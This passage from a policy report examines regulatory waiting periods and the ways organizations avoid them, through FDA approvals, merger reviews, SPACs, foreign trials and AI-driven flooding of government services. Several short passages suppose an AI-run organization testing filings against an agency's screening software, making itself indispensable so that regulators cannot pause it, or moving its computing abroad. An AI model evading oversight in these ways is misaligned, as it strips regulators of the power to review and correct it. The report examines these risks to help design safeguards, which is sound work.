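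The 93% figure makes the result look better than it was, because the remaining applications included the best-selling brands, which needed the most careful work. The FDA authorized its first e-cigarette, a Vuse device, in October 2021. It rejected Juul's products in June 2022, later withdrew the rejection, and authorized them in July 2025, almost five years after the deadline.

Makers could also keep selling while they waited, so pre-clearance did not keep these products off the market until they were reviewed. A company could apply for every product it had, however weak the evidence, and gain up to a year of sales. Many products stayed on sale even after that year. A backlog can therefore have the same effect as approval if the rule exempts products already on sale.

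### The merger wave of 2021

The antitrust agencies faced a surge in filings under the opposite default, in which a merger can proceed if they don't act before the waiting period ends. The number of reported mergers more than doubled in fiscal year 2021, but the agencies' annual reports show only a small rise in full investigations compared with 2019, the last year before the pandemic.

| Fiscal year | Mergers reported | Second requests | Share of eligible mergers |
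|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 65 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% |

At the earlier rate of 3.0%, the agencies would have issued about 100 second requests in 2021. The 35 or so additional mergers they would have investigated may not all have been harmful, because a boom driven by cheap borrowing could have brought in more harmless deals. But investigations stayed so steady while filings rose that staffing probably limited them.

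The agencies could not stop the 30-day clock. That February they suspended early termination, citing the volume of filings and the change of administration, but the suspension gave them no extra days for difficult deals.

On 3 August 2021 the FTC announced that it had begun sending form letters to some companies whose deals it could not fully investigate within the waiting period. The letters told them that the investigation remained open and that they would close the deal at their own risk. The FTC could already challenge a completed merger, so the letters gave it no new power. It sent them to discourage companies from treating the end of the waiting period as a sign that it had no objection.

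After such a letter, a cautious buyer might delay closing or keep the two businesses separate for a while, but a bolder one could close the same day and bet that an overworked agency would not follow up. The agency also could not explain its concerns in the letters, because staff often had not had time to form a view.

### When software writes the filings

A court deadline set off the rush of e-cigarette applications. AI could produce similar surges in many places at once by making applications easier to write. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, call this "agentic flooding", a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a public service.

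They searched 12 countries for examples in 13 areas of government, including courts, taxes, benefits and public consultations. They included a case only if AI could plausibly make the request easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source linked the change to AI. Of the 2,288 services they considered, 84 in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria. In 58 of the 84, government officials themselves linked the change to AI.

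In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of AI systems navigating government websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in court cases in 2025. Some letters in those court cases were more than 4,000 pages long.

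The researchers do not claim that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and in some of those the figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The selection of cases may also exaggerate the role of text, because an official can recognize an AI-written letter more easily than a form that AI filled in. The three researchers used AI models to find and classify the cases, and one researcher checked them by hand.

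Governments can quickly reduce demand with measures such as fees, identity checks and limits on how often one person may apply. They had made requests harder to submit in 14 of the 84 cases. Japanese officials blocked some comments on an energy plan based on the sender's internet address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues think such measures would stop most surges, but they base this on earlier surges and did not measure the effect in their own cases. They also warn that fees and in-person appointments keep out poorer people and those who struggle with bureaucracy, who may need the service most. Limiting the number of letters also would not prevent someone from sending a 4,000-page letter.

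Most of these cases involve members of the public, so they provide little direct evidence of how companies would behave. The closest link to companies is firms that file claims for other people in return for a share of the money, as some already do for delayed flights. These firms make more money by filing more claims, and AI lowers their cost per claim.

The remedies would also affect companies differently from individuals. A $1,000 fee would keep many people from making a claim they are entitled to, but 300 pointless filings would cost a company only $300,000. To deter companies, fees would have to rise steeply with each extra filing. A company could get around a limit per applicant by setting up subsidiaries, so the agency would have to count a whole corporate group as one applicant. That rule would serve the same purpose as the SEC's ban on overlapping trading plans.

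Some of the acts that require a filing are also much easier to multiply than others. An AI-run organization could write a thousand product variations or proposed rule changes in a day, but it could not arrange a thousand real mergers that fast, because each needs a seller who agrees to a price. For mergers, the greater danger is that a company answers a second request with far more documents than staff can read.

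### Faster reviewers

Agencies can use AI too. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that it could help them process masses of claims and comments, and help courts and Congress check their decisions. In his example, the US government took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard and had to deal with 700,000 comments. Federal agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI, while the government is cutting its expert staff.

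In the earlier example, tools that quadrupled the agency's capacity would let it review all 400 filings. But applicants can buy similar tools. If they then sent 1,600 filings a month, 1,200 would go unread or join the backlog, four times as many as before. Extra capacity therefore works best with a limit on filings.

Governments had introduced AI tools in 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases, nearly always for a single step such as sorting comments or spotting fake medical certificates. Many countries' laws restrict fully automated decisions, so people still have to make the final judgment. Software could safely do some of the earlier work, such as finding duplicates and missing documents. If it also decided which filings a person reads, applicants could test a harmful proposal on a similar program and reword it until the program no longer flagged it. Agencies could make this harder by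 having staff read a random sample of the filings the software passed.

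## Emergency and fast-track exceptions

Even an agency with enough reviewers can be too slow for an epidemic or a failing bank. In such cases waiting may do more harm than the delayed action would, so nearly every law that makes organizations wait also lets someone relax the rule.

An organization usually has to ask an official to grant an exception, but the American law on mass layoffs lets employers invoke its exceptions themselves. A company trying to raise money to stay open may give workers less than 60 days' notice of a closure if it reasonably believes that the news would scare off its lenders. A court examines that belief only if the workers sue.

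| What the exception relaxes | Example | Who grants it | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence needed | Emergency use authorization, accelerated approval | The FDA | A lower standard of proof |
| The time in the queue | National priority voucher | Senior FDA officials | The normal standard of proof |
| The wait before closing | Sale of a failing bank | The buyer's regulator | Approval of the deal |

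### Emergency use during the pandemic

The FDA may authorize a product without the proof it usually requires if the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies doing so. The product need only be one that "may be effective", but its known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative can be available. Congress created this power in 2004, mainly to prepare for biological and chemical attacks.

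On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency authorization for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to treat hospitalized Covid-19 patients who could not join a trial. The evidence was laboratory results and reports on small numbers of patients. In June a British trial with about 4,700 patients found no benefit. In its final results, 27% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received only usual care. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, after 79 days.

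The agency asked the vaccine makers for much more evidence, although the legal minimum was the same. It wanted at least half the participants in each trial to have been followed for two months after their last dose. In Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people, 162 caught Covid-19 after a placebo and 8 after the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Pfizer applied on 20 November 2020, and the FDA authorized the vaccine 21 days later. It granted full approval in August 2021, based on longer follow-up. The emergency standard therefore lets officials authorize a product on weak or strong evidence, and the public depends on how much they choose to demand.

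### Approval on early signs of benefit

The FDA set up accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, as a permanent route for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can qualify by showing that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer trial can measure whether tumors shrink without waiting to see whether patients live longer. The company generally has to run a confirmatory trial afterward to show that the benefit is real. The Covid-19 vaccines did not use this route, as NPR (2023) pointed out.

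*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* followed 90 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported on a similar study of 50 products for other diseases.

| Outcome | Cancer uses | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit verified, or regular approval granted | 51 (57%) | 19 (38%) |
| Still on accelerated approval | 23 (26%) | 28 (56%) |
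| Withdrawn | 16 (18%) | 3 (6%) |

Regular approval does not always mean that patients live longer. Of the 90 cancer uses, 27 had evidence of longer survival, 30 had no such evidence, and 33 had too little information to tell. According to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), another study found that 63% of 46 cancer drugs had moved to regular approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. So at least nine drugs must have gained regular approval without showing a benefit in those trials.

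The confirmatory trial may also use the same endpoint as the first, as RAPS reports was the case for seven of the non-cancer products. If that endpoint is a surrogate, a second success makes the first result more believable but still doesn't show that patients feel better or live longer.

### Priority vouchers and the two-month review

The FDA's national priority vouchers, announced in June 2025, speed up drug review without changing the standard of proof. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months for a decision, compared with six months or more under the agency's other priority programs. Staff read parts of an application as they arrive and discuss it with senior officials. Vouchers can go to drugs that meet a large medical need, or to drugs whose makers move production to the United States or make them more affordable.

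How fast these reviews are depends on when the count begins. Eli Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron, approved on 1 April 2026, has three possible figures:

| Start of the count | Days to approval |
|---|---|
| The FDA announced the voucher | 146 |
| The FDA received the application | 71 |
| "Filing", the FDA's own starting point | 50 |

FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026) gives the 50-day figure and says the decision came 294 days before the normal deadline. In *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), the consumer group CSPI calculated an average of 102 days for the first seven approvals, but it had to count from the announcement of each voucher. One cancer drug was approved three days after its voucher, so staff had evidently done most of the work already. CSPI has asked the FDA to publish the time from filing to decision for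 every drug.

Orforglipron's approval rested on two randomized trials in which patients took the drug for 72 weeks, and no voucher could have shortened those trials. Rarer harms will take much longer to find. In its approval letter, the FDA requires Lilly to monitor cases of one thyroid cancer for at least 15 years and deliver the final report in August 2043. The agency also requires such studies after ordinary reviews.

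Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, thinks one or two months is too short for a thorough review (Eglovitch 2026, in *DIA*). CSPI cites a study in which drugs from the FDA's older fast-track programs needed safety changes to their labels 38% more often than other drugs. That study predates the vouchers, and drugs for serious diseases may have more side effects however long the review takes. Reviewers have also been able to slow down. BioSpace's *FDA delays decision for Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron, other priority voucher awardees* reported that the agency extended its reviews of four voucher drugs in January 2026, and that it had found worrying safety signals, including two seizures, for one of them, the diabetes treatment Tzield.

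The choice of drugs is a more serious problem. Ten of the 22 vouchers went to products of companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and CSPI could find no stated reason for 13. Associated Press' *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reported that staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for a presidential news conference on their price cuts. Congress created the FDA's other priority review programs but never specifically authorized this one, according to Public Citizen's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026). According to an FDA slide the group quotes, managers "may override" the reviewers under existing procedures. The FDA responds that review teams still make independent recommendations and that the usual drug or biologics center makes the decision.

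In November 2026, BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relayed a Reuters report that the FDA had quietly shelved the program. By then, 12 of the program's 22 drugs had won approval, and the agency had awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. The FDA said work under the program was continuing. A fast track that depends on one official's initiative can disappear when that official leaves, even while companies are planning around it.

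### Selling a bank over a weekend

A bank that wants to buy another normally needs its federal regulator's approval under the Bank Merger Act. The regulator asks the Department of Justice for a report on competition, and the banks publish notice of the deal. After approval, the banks usually have to wait 30 days, or 15 if the department agrees, to give the department time to sue. In an emergency, the wait can fall to five days. If the regulator finds that it must act immediately to prevent a bank's probable failure, it can skip the notice and the report, and the banks can close the deal as soon as the regulator approves it.

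First Republic, a California bank with about $229 billion in assets, needed that last exception in 2023. Customers had withdrawn about $100 billion in the first three months of the year, after two other banks failed. The bank published the figures on 24 April, and its share price collapsed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, took final bids on Sunday 30 April. Before dawn on Monday, California closed the bank, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase, and JPMorgan's regulator approved the purchase. All 84 branches opened that day under their new owner.

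A 30-day wait would have been pointless because depositors would have emptied the bank long before it ended. But the sale also enlarged JPMorgan, already the largest American bank. JPMorgan held more than 10% of the country's deposits, which would normally have barred it from buying a bank in another state, but the law also exempts purchases of failing banks from that limit. Smaller banks had bid too, but the FDIC must generally choose the offer that costs its insurance fund least, so it had little freedom to choose one of them to protect competition.

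The exception also removes most later review. The Department of Justice must challenge a bank merger before the earliest time the banks may close. When they may close immediately, the department has practically no time to sue, and the law then bars most antitrust challenges to the merger itself. An ordinary company that closes a deal after its HSR wait has no such protection.

### Can an organization create its own emergency?

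If emergencies lift the rules, an organization might gain by becoming too fragile or too necessary for officials to delay. First Republic is a poor example of the fragility strategy. It did choose a fragile business, with long-term mortgages at low fixed rates and about two-thirds of its deposits above the insurance limit. But its failure wiped out its shareholders and its managers lost their jobs, while the waiver benefited JPMorgan, which had earlier deposited $5 billion to help prevent the failure.

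But a company's financial weakness has influenced a drug decision. In 2016 FDA scientists opposed accelerated approval for Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, because the main study had only 12 boys. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, overruled them. According to an internal memo by the agency's acting chief scientist, Woodcock had warned that Sarepta would lack the money to keep studying this drug and similar ones unless it was approved. She also had medical reasons for her decision, and nothing suggests that Sarepta had made itself short of money on purpose, but the same argument would apply equally to a company that had done so.

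There is better evidence that organizations try to become too important to stop. Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani estimated in 2013 that banks paid at least $15 billion extra for eight mergers that took them past $100 billion in assets, a size at which investors might expect the government to rescue them. Some of that premium may reflect other advantages of size. In 2015 New York's mayor proposed to limit Uber's growth. Uber appealed to its riders by adding a feature to its app that showed the long waits it predicted under the limit. The city dropped the plan but imposed a limit three years later.

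None of these cases shows an organization deliberately causing an emergency to escape a waiting period. That remains conjecture, though an AI-run organization could plausibly become necessary much faster than Uber did. If hundreds of hospitals let one such organization order their medicines, a regulator could not halt it for 30 days without endangering patients, even if nobody had planned it that way. Regulators would need to make the hospitals have a working substitute in place before they came to depend on the organization. They would also do well to exempt only the urgent task, getting medicines to the hospitals, and keep the wait for everything else the organization wanted to do.

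### Expiry dates and unfinished trials

An organization has less to gain from contriving to qualify for an exception if the exception expires automatically. An emergency use authorization ends when the FDA revokes it or when the declaration behind it ends. Those declarations originally lapsed after a year unless the health secretary renewed them, but Congress removed that limit in 2013. The United States ended its Covid-19 public health emergency in May 2023, yet vaccine authorizations continued under a separate declaration until August 2025.

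Accelerated approval has no automatic end, and companies often finish their confirmatory trials late. HCPLive, a medical news site, reported on a study of 100 such trials completed or due by September 2021, of which 54 were late. *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* (Craven, 2022) reports that government inspectors found four applications more than five years past their deadlines.

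A drug can stay on the market for years after its confirmatory trial fails. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. The FDA proposed to withdraw the drug in 2020, but its maker contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. A company can keep selling its drug during such a dispute, so it has a financial incentive to prolong it.

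Congress responded in December 2022 with a new withdrawal process, which *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes as more streamlined than the lengthy old one. The FDA may now also require a company to start its confirmatory trial before the drug gets accelerated approval. That should help, because Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) reported that cancer drugs whose trials were already running moved to regular approval faster. An early start may not explain the whole difference, since trials of better drugs may enroll patients and finish sooner.

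NPR noted that most of the new powers are optional, and the FDA has resisted at least one attempt to limit its discretion. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found problems with 3 of the 24 drugs it examined. It recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to its internal accelerated approval council for advice. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any change.

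A stricter rule would let the approval lapse on a fixed date unless the company had delivered its results, so the company would bear the loss from its own delay. Patients would also be harmed if a useful drug lost approval because its trial had recruited slowly, so the FDA would need a power to extend the date, with published reasons.

The European Commission can waive the waiting period for a merger and still review the deal. When Banco Popular failed in June 2017, Santander bought it overnight for one euro, and the Commission let Santander take control before the merger review was complete. The Commission cleared the deal two months later. It could have demanded changes, but by then Santander owned the bank, and separating the two would have been risky.

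## Using another legal form or another country

A company that doesn't qualify for an exception can sometimes get the same result through a different kind of transaction. For example, private companies merge with a listed shell company to avoid an ordinary public offering. A company can also sometimes do the restricted act in a country with weaker rules, as drug companies do when they run their first human trials abroad.

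### The stages of a public offering

American securities law divides an initial public offering (IPO) into three stages. Before a company files its registration statement, it generally may not offer shares to the public. During the waiting period after filing, it can make oral offers and some written ones but can't sign binding agreements to sell, according to Free Writings' *What's the Deal* (2022). It can sell shares only once the statement takes effect. Securities lawyers call unlawful early offers "gun jumping", as Free Writings' *IPOs, Follow-On Offerings, Road Shows, and Earnings Guidance* (2018) explains. The merger rule of the same name is unrelated.

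Most companies first send the SEC a confidential draft. Staff usually take about four weeks to reply with comments, and several rounds of answers and amendments may follow. The company must publish the filing at least 15 days before its "road show", in which managers present the business to investors. Few companies do what MapLight did during the shutdown and use the 20-day rule to skip the staff's approval.

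The threat of lawsuits adds another check. If the registration statement contains an important error, investors can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. They can also sue the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, unless the banks can show they investigated with reasonable care. Companies going public this way therefore rarely publish forecasts.

### Listing the shell first

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) lists on a stock exchange before it has a business. Its founders, called sponsors, sell units to the public at $10 each. A unit is usually a share plus part of a warrant, which is a right to buy another share later at a set price. Nearly all the money goes into a trust that holds short-term government debt. The sponsors then have 12 to 24 months to find a private company to merge with, and exchange rules let them extend this to at most 36 months, according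 to National Law Review's *SPAC 4.1* (2026). When they announce a merger, each shareholder can take part or redeem their shares for a portion of the trust. After the merger, the private company is publicly listed.

SEC staff can easily review the shell's own IPO because the shell has no business to describe. They review the private company later, when they comment on the merger documents. Shareholders then vote, and fraud laws apply throughout. Liability was the main check that used to be lighter. The private company often did not sign the registration statement, no underwriter clearly had to investigate the company, and many lawyers thought a 1995 law protected its forecasts from lawsuits.

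The truck maker Nikola, for example, had almost no revenue when it announced a SPAC merger in March 2020, and it told investors to expect $3.2 billion by 2024. A jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022 over his statements to investors, though President Trump later pardoned him. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025.

### Is a SPAC faster?

Srivastava and Kalita (2026) reported in *Defense, space firms turn to SPACs as investor appetite soars* that young defense and space companies were turning to SPACs partly for speed. Some well-known listings are weaker evidence that SPACs are faster.

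| Company | Route | First public announcement | Listed or merged | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivian | IPO | 27 August 2021 | 10 November 2021 | 75 |
| Nikola | SPAC | 3 March 2020 | 3 June 2020 | 92 |
| Airbnb | IPO | 19 August 2020 | 10 December 2020 | 113 |
| Lucid | SPAC | 22 February 2021 | 23 July 2021 | 151 |
| Trump Media | SPAC | 20 October 2021 | 25 March 2024 | 887 |

The count starts when the company said it had sent the SEC a draft, for IPOs, or when the parties announced the merger, for SPACs. Neither count includes the months of private preparation, and five famous companies aren't a fair sample. But Rivian, Nikola and Lucid were all electric vehicle makers with little or no revenue, and Rivian, the only one of the three to hold an IPO, had the shortest wait. Trump Media waited more than two years, largely because the SEC investigated its SPAC for misleading investors about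 early merger talks. The SPAC agreed to pay $18 million if the merger closed.

A SPAC may offer more certainty than speed. In an IPO, a company learns its share price only after months of work, while in a SPAC deal it negotiates the price at the start. In Reuters' *SPACs are back, thanks to Wall Street's mega-IPO frenzy*, the lawyer Michelle Gasaway cited easier negotiation over value and flexible timing as advantages of SPACs. The certainty is limited because nobody knows until the vote how many shareholders will redeem their shares.

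With a SPAC, part of the wait also happens in advance. The shell that merged with Nikola had listed two years earlier. At the end of March 2026, 226 SPACs were looking for a company to buy, with $43.7 billion in trust. SPACs resemble the overlapping trading plans that the SEC banned for executives, because people start both before knowing what they will use them for. The resemblance is only partial, because the SEC still has to review the merger.

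### Who pays for the shortcut

A SPAC's sponsors usually pay a token price for founder shares that make up a fifth of the total. Suppose a SPAC sells 20 million shares for $200 million and its sponsors get another 5 million almost free. If we ignore warrants and fees, the cash behind each remaining share depends on how many shareholders redeem.

| Public shares redeemed | Cash left | Shares left | Cash per share |
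|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | 25 million | $8.00 |
| Half | $100 million | 15 million | $6.67 |
| 90% | $20 million | 7 million | $2.86 |

Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan (2020), in *A Sober Look at SPACs*, examined 47 SPACs that merged in 2019 and the first half of 2020. The median SPAC held $6.67 in cash per share when it merged, the same as in the middle row, although the real SPACs also had warrants, fees and money from outside investors. A private company that accepts such shares at $10 each sells part of itself for too little, unless it has inflated its own value to match. Klausner and colleagues found that share prices fell after most mergers, and fell further when the SPAC held less cash per share. This suggests that the SPAC's remaining shareholders paid most of the cost.

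Those shareholders typically lost a third or more of their money in the year after a merger, according to Institutional Investor's *SPAC Costs are Far Higher Than Previously Realized Study Finds* (2020). Investors who redeemed got their money back and could keep their warrants. Minmo Gahng, Jay Ritter and Donghang Zhang estimated in 2021 that investors who bought at the SPAC's IPO and redeemed at the best time earned about 12% a year at almost no risk.

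Losses got worse for companies that listed through SPACs in 2020 and 2021, whose shares had fallen by more than 60% on average by December 2022. Ordinary IPOs from the same years had fallen by 36%, so a weak market explains more than half of the decline. *Was the SPAC Crash Predictable*, a follow-up to the 2020 study, found that net cash per share again predicted which companies would do badly, even after controlling for other factors.

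### The SEC's 2024 rules

SEC rules that took effect in July 2024 narrowed the gap between the two routes. They also require SPACs to disclose sponsors' pay, conflicts of interest and dilution, according to the SEC's *SPACs, Shell Companies, and Projections* (2024).

| | Ordinary IPO | SPAC merger before the rules | SPAC merger now |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC staff review the business | Yes | Yes | Yes |
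| Private company liable for errors in the registration statement | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Legal protection for forecasts | No | Disputed | No |
| A bank clearly liable as underwriter | Yes | No | Depends on the facts |
| Minimum time to read the documents | 15 days before the road show | No general SEC minimum | 20 days before the vote |

The last row describes a waiting period for investors. The SPAC has to send shareholders the merger documents at least 20 calendar days before they vote, or the longest period local law allows if that is shorter. No official uses this time to judge the merger. The wait gives shareholders a chance to work out how much cash backs their shares and to redeem them if it is too little. Someone who buys the shares later does not have that choice.

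The SEC had also proposed a rule that would have treated more banks as underwriters of the merger. It issued guidance instead, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Underwriter liability is therefore the greatest remaining difference, because a bank that can't tell whether it is liable has less reason to investigate thoroughly.

The number of SPAC IPOs had already dropped from 613 in 2021 to 31 in 2023, so the rules did not cause the crash. They didn't prevent a recovery either, as SPACs held 144 IPOs in 2025 and another 152 by late September 2026. The market may have cooled since then. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Investors, Including Trump Associates, Cut IPO Plans by $2Bln* (2026), cites a December Bloomberg report that SPACs were cutting nearly $2 billion from their IPO plans.

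By 2025, though, investors were taking most of their money back. In every quarter that year, the median SPAC lost more than 90% of its public shares to redemptions. The average SPAC raised $211 million that year, so losing 90% would leave about $21 million. About 36% of mergers in the first half of 2026 closed with no new outside money, compared with 5% in 2021. In such mergers, the company gets a stock exchange listing but little of the money that an IPO would raise.

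The SPAC rules may change. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called them "rather controversial" and promised a review, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Says Rules on Blank-Check Companies to Be Reviewed* (2025). Under a separate rule, a company that lists through a SPAC must wait 12 months before it can use Form S-3, a short form that makes later share sales much quicker. The SEC proposed removing that wait in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026). Such companies would still face tighter conditions on resales of their shares, according to Ervine's *SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal Would Help De-SPAC Companies* (2026). The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late November. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expected final versions of some of the agency's major reforms in early 2027.

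Exchanges had already closed a similar shortcut, merging with an ordinary shell company. Since 2011, a company that does this has generally had to trade for a year and publish a year's audited accounts before it can list on a major exchange. Listed SPACs are exempt, and in December 2025 Nasdaq extended the exemption to SPACs it had delisted for missing their merger deadline, according to Mondaq's *Going Public*. The one-year wait therefore gives a private company a strong reason to choose a SPAC over another kind of shell.

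### Clinical trials abroad

The FDA's 30-day wait before a first human trial does not apply to a trial held entirely outside the United States. A company can still use the results in an American application if the trial met international standards for good clinical practice and the FDA can check the data. In Australia, a company can start most early trials once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the national regulator, which does not review the science.

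Running a trial in Australia to avoid the FDA's 30-day wait saves little time, because the Australian ethics review also takes weeks. A company may save more time on the animal tests and manufacturing data that the FDA expects before the first dose. It can also save money, because Australia refunds up to 43.5% of eligible research spending to small companies, including those with no taxable profits.

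Foreign trials are far too common for the 30-day rule to be the main cause. The US health department's inspector general found that 80% of the drug applications approved in fiscal year 2008 contained foreign trial data, and that more than half of the participants were abroad. Most of these foreign participants were in large late-stage trials, where the FDA's initial wait hardly matters but a company can save months by enrolling patients faster. Seth Glickman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that a leading hospital in India charged less than a tenth as much per patient as a second-tier American one. Lower costs and faster enrollment probably explain most of the move abroad. Some companies also need local data because they plan to sell the drug in those countries.

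FDA supervision is weaker abroad. The inspector general found that the agency had inspected 0.7% of foreign trial sites and 1.9% of American ones. These figures are old, but running a trial in several distant countries still makes it harder for the FDA to check the work in person.

### Launching devices first in Europe

Speed seems to have mattered more for medical devices. In Europe, private organizations called notified bodies certify devices. Under Europe's old rules, a maker of a high-risk device mostly had to show that the device was safe and worked as designed, while the FDA also wanted proof that it helped patients. Josh Makower, Aabed Meer and Lyn Denend surveyed about 200 American device companies in 2010. For high-risk devices, the companies reported an average of 54 months from first contacting the FDA to approval, compared with 11 months in Europe. Industry groups supported the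 survey, and companies with complaints may have been more likely to answer it, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference.

European patients got new devices sooner but bore more of the risk. In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Thomas Hwang and colleagues compared 309 devices. Of those approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for differences between the devices, the European group's rate was 2.9 times the American group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). Weaker review may not explain the whole gap, because makers may have chosen Europe for their more experimental devices.

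Europe then tightened its rules, and the response gives better evidence of companies' motives. Since May 2021 device makers have needed stronger clinical evidence, and approval has slowed as notified bodies have struggled to keep up. In a 2022 survey by the trade group MedTech Europe, about half of the manufacturers said they were giving Europe lower priority for the first approval of new devices, or planned to. The group was campaigning to change the rules, but its members' answers fit the earlier pattern of companies going to Europe when approval was faster there.

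### Próspera and experimental treatments

Some places try to attract companies by letting them choose their rules. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets businesses in regulated industries adopt the rules of certain foreign countries or propose their own, as long as they carry insurance. The American start-up Minicircle has offered a gene therapy there for a reported price of about $25,000. The therapy aims to raise levels of follistatin, a protein involved in muscle growth. Selling it in the United States would require FDA approval, which could take years of trials.

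Speed is part of the zone's appeal, but far less happens there than in ordinary foreign trials. A few clinics and start-ups account for most of the known activity. A company can earn money from people who travel to the zone, but it can't reach insured patients or most doctors at home. If it doesn't run a proper controlled trial, it also won't have the evidence it needs to sell anywhere else.

A special jurisdiction can also lose its status. Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera in April 2022, and its Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera says its original legal guarantees still protect it. It has continued to operate and has claimed almost $11 billion from Honduras in international arbitration.

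American states are creating milder versions. In 2025 Montana set up licenses for clinics that offer drugs that have passed only phase 1 trials. Federal drug law still applies, and the clinics need manufacturers willing to supply them.

### When moving doesn't help

A company that runs its drug trials abroad still needs the FDA's approval to sell to Americans. Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent asked the FDA to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, based mainly on a trial held only in China. In February 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run another trial relevant to American patients, and the agency refused approval the next month. But in October 2023 the FDA approved toripalimab, another Chinese drug, for a rare cancer of the upper throat, based largely on trials in Asia.

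The same distinction would matter for an AI-run organization, which could move its computing to another country much faster than a drug company could move a trial. It could easily avoid a waiting period on experiments carried out in one country, but a waiting period on sales to that country's customers would still apply unless they traveled to the organization, as Minicircle's do. Regulators would also need a way to block internet sales from abroad.

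Large mergers are harder to move to another country because the companies already have customers in many places. Each country's authority can insist on its own review, so the companies usually have to wait for the slowest one. Microsoft's $68.7 billion purchase of the video game company Activision Blizzard, announced on 18 January 2022, is a good test of this.

| Place | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
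| Brazil | Cleared | October 2022 |
| European Union | Cleared with conditions | 15 May 2023 |
| China | Cleared | 19 May 2023 |
| United States | Court refused to halt the deal | 10 July 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Blocked on 26 April, revised deal cleared | 13 October 2023 |

Microsoft closed the deal on the day of the British approval, 633 days after announcing it and 95 days after the American ruling. It could not easily leave Britain out, because both companies did business there and Microsoft would have had to give up a large market or defy the Competition and Markets Authority.

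Microsoft had some control over the British delay, however. The authority feared that Microsoft would dominate cloud gaming, in which people stream games over the internet. In August 2023 Microsoft proposed a new deal in which the French company Ubisoft would get most of Activision's cloud streaming rights outside Europe, and the authority cleared it 52 days later. Microsoft might have saved several months by making this offer earlier.

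An authority can also stop a merger by failing to decide before the companies' deadline. In October 2016, the American chipmaker Qualcomm agreed to buy its Dutch rival NXP, at a price that later rose to $44 billion. By July 2018, eight of the nine authorities whose approval it needed had approved the purchase, but China had not answered by the companies' final deadline. Qualcomm dropped the purchase and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

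## Government review of AI models before release

No general American law requires a developer to wait or get permission before releasing a new AI model, but in 2026 the federal government began asking developers to wait. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, a developer can let officials examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other outsiders.

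### From 90 days to 30

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic at first gave it to only about 50 organizations, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the delay reportedly came after calls from David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

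According to Tom's Hardware, that draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Companies reportedly wanted 14 days. Mondaq describes the final 30-day period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those who opposed regulation.

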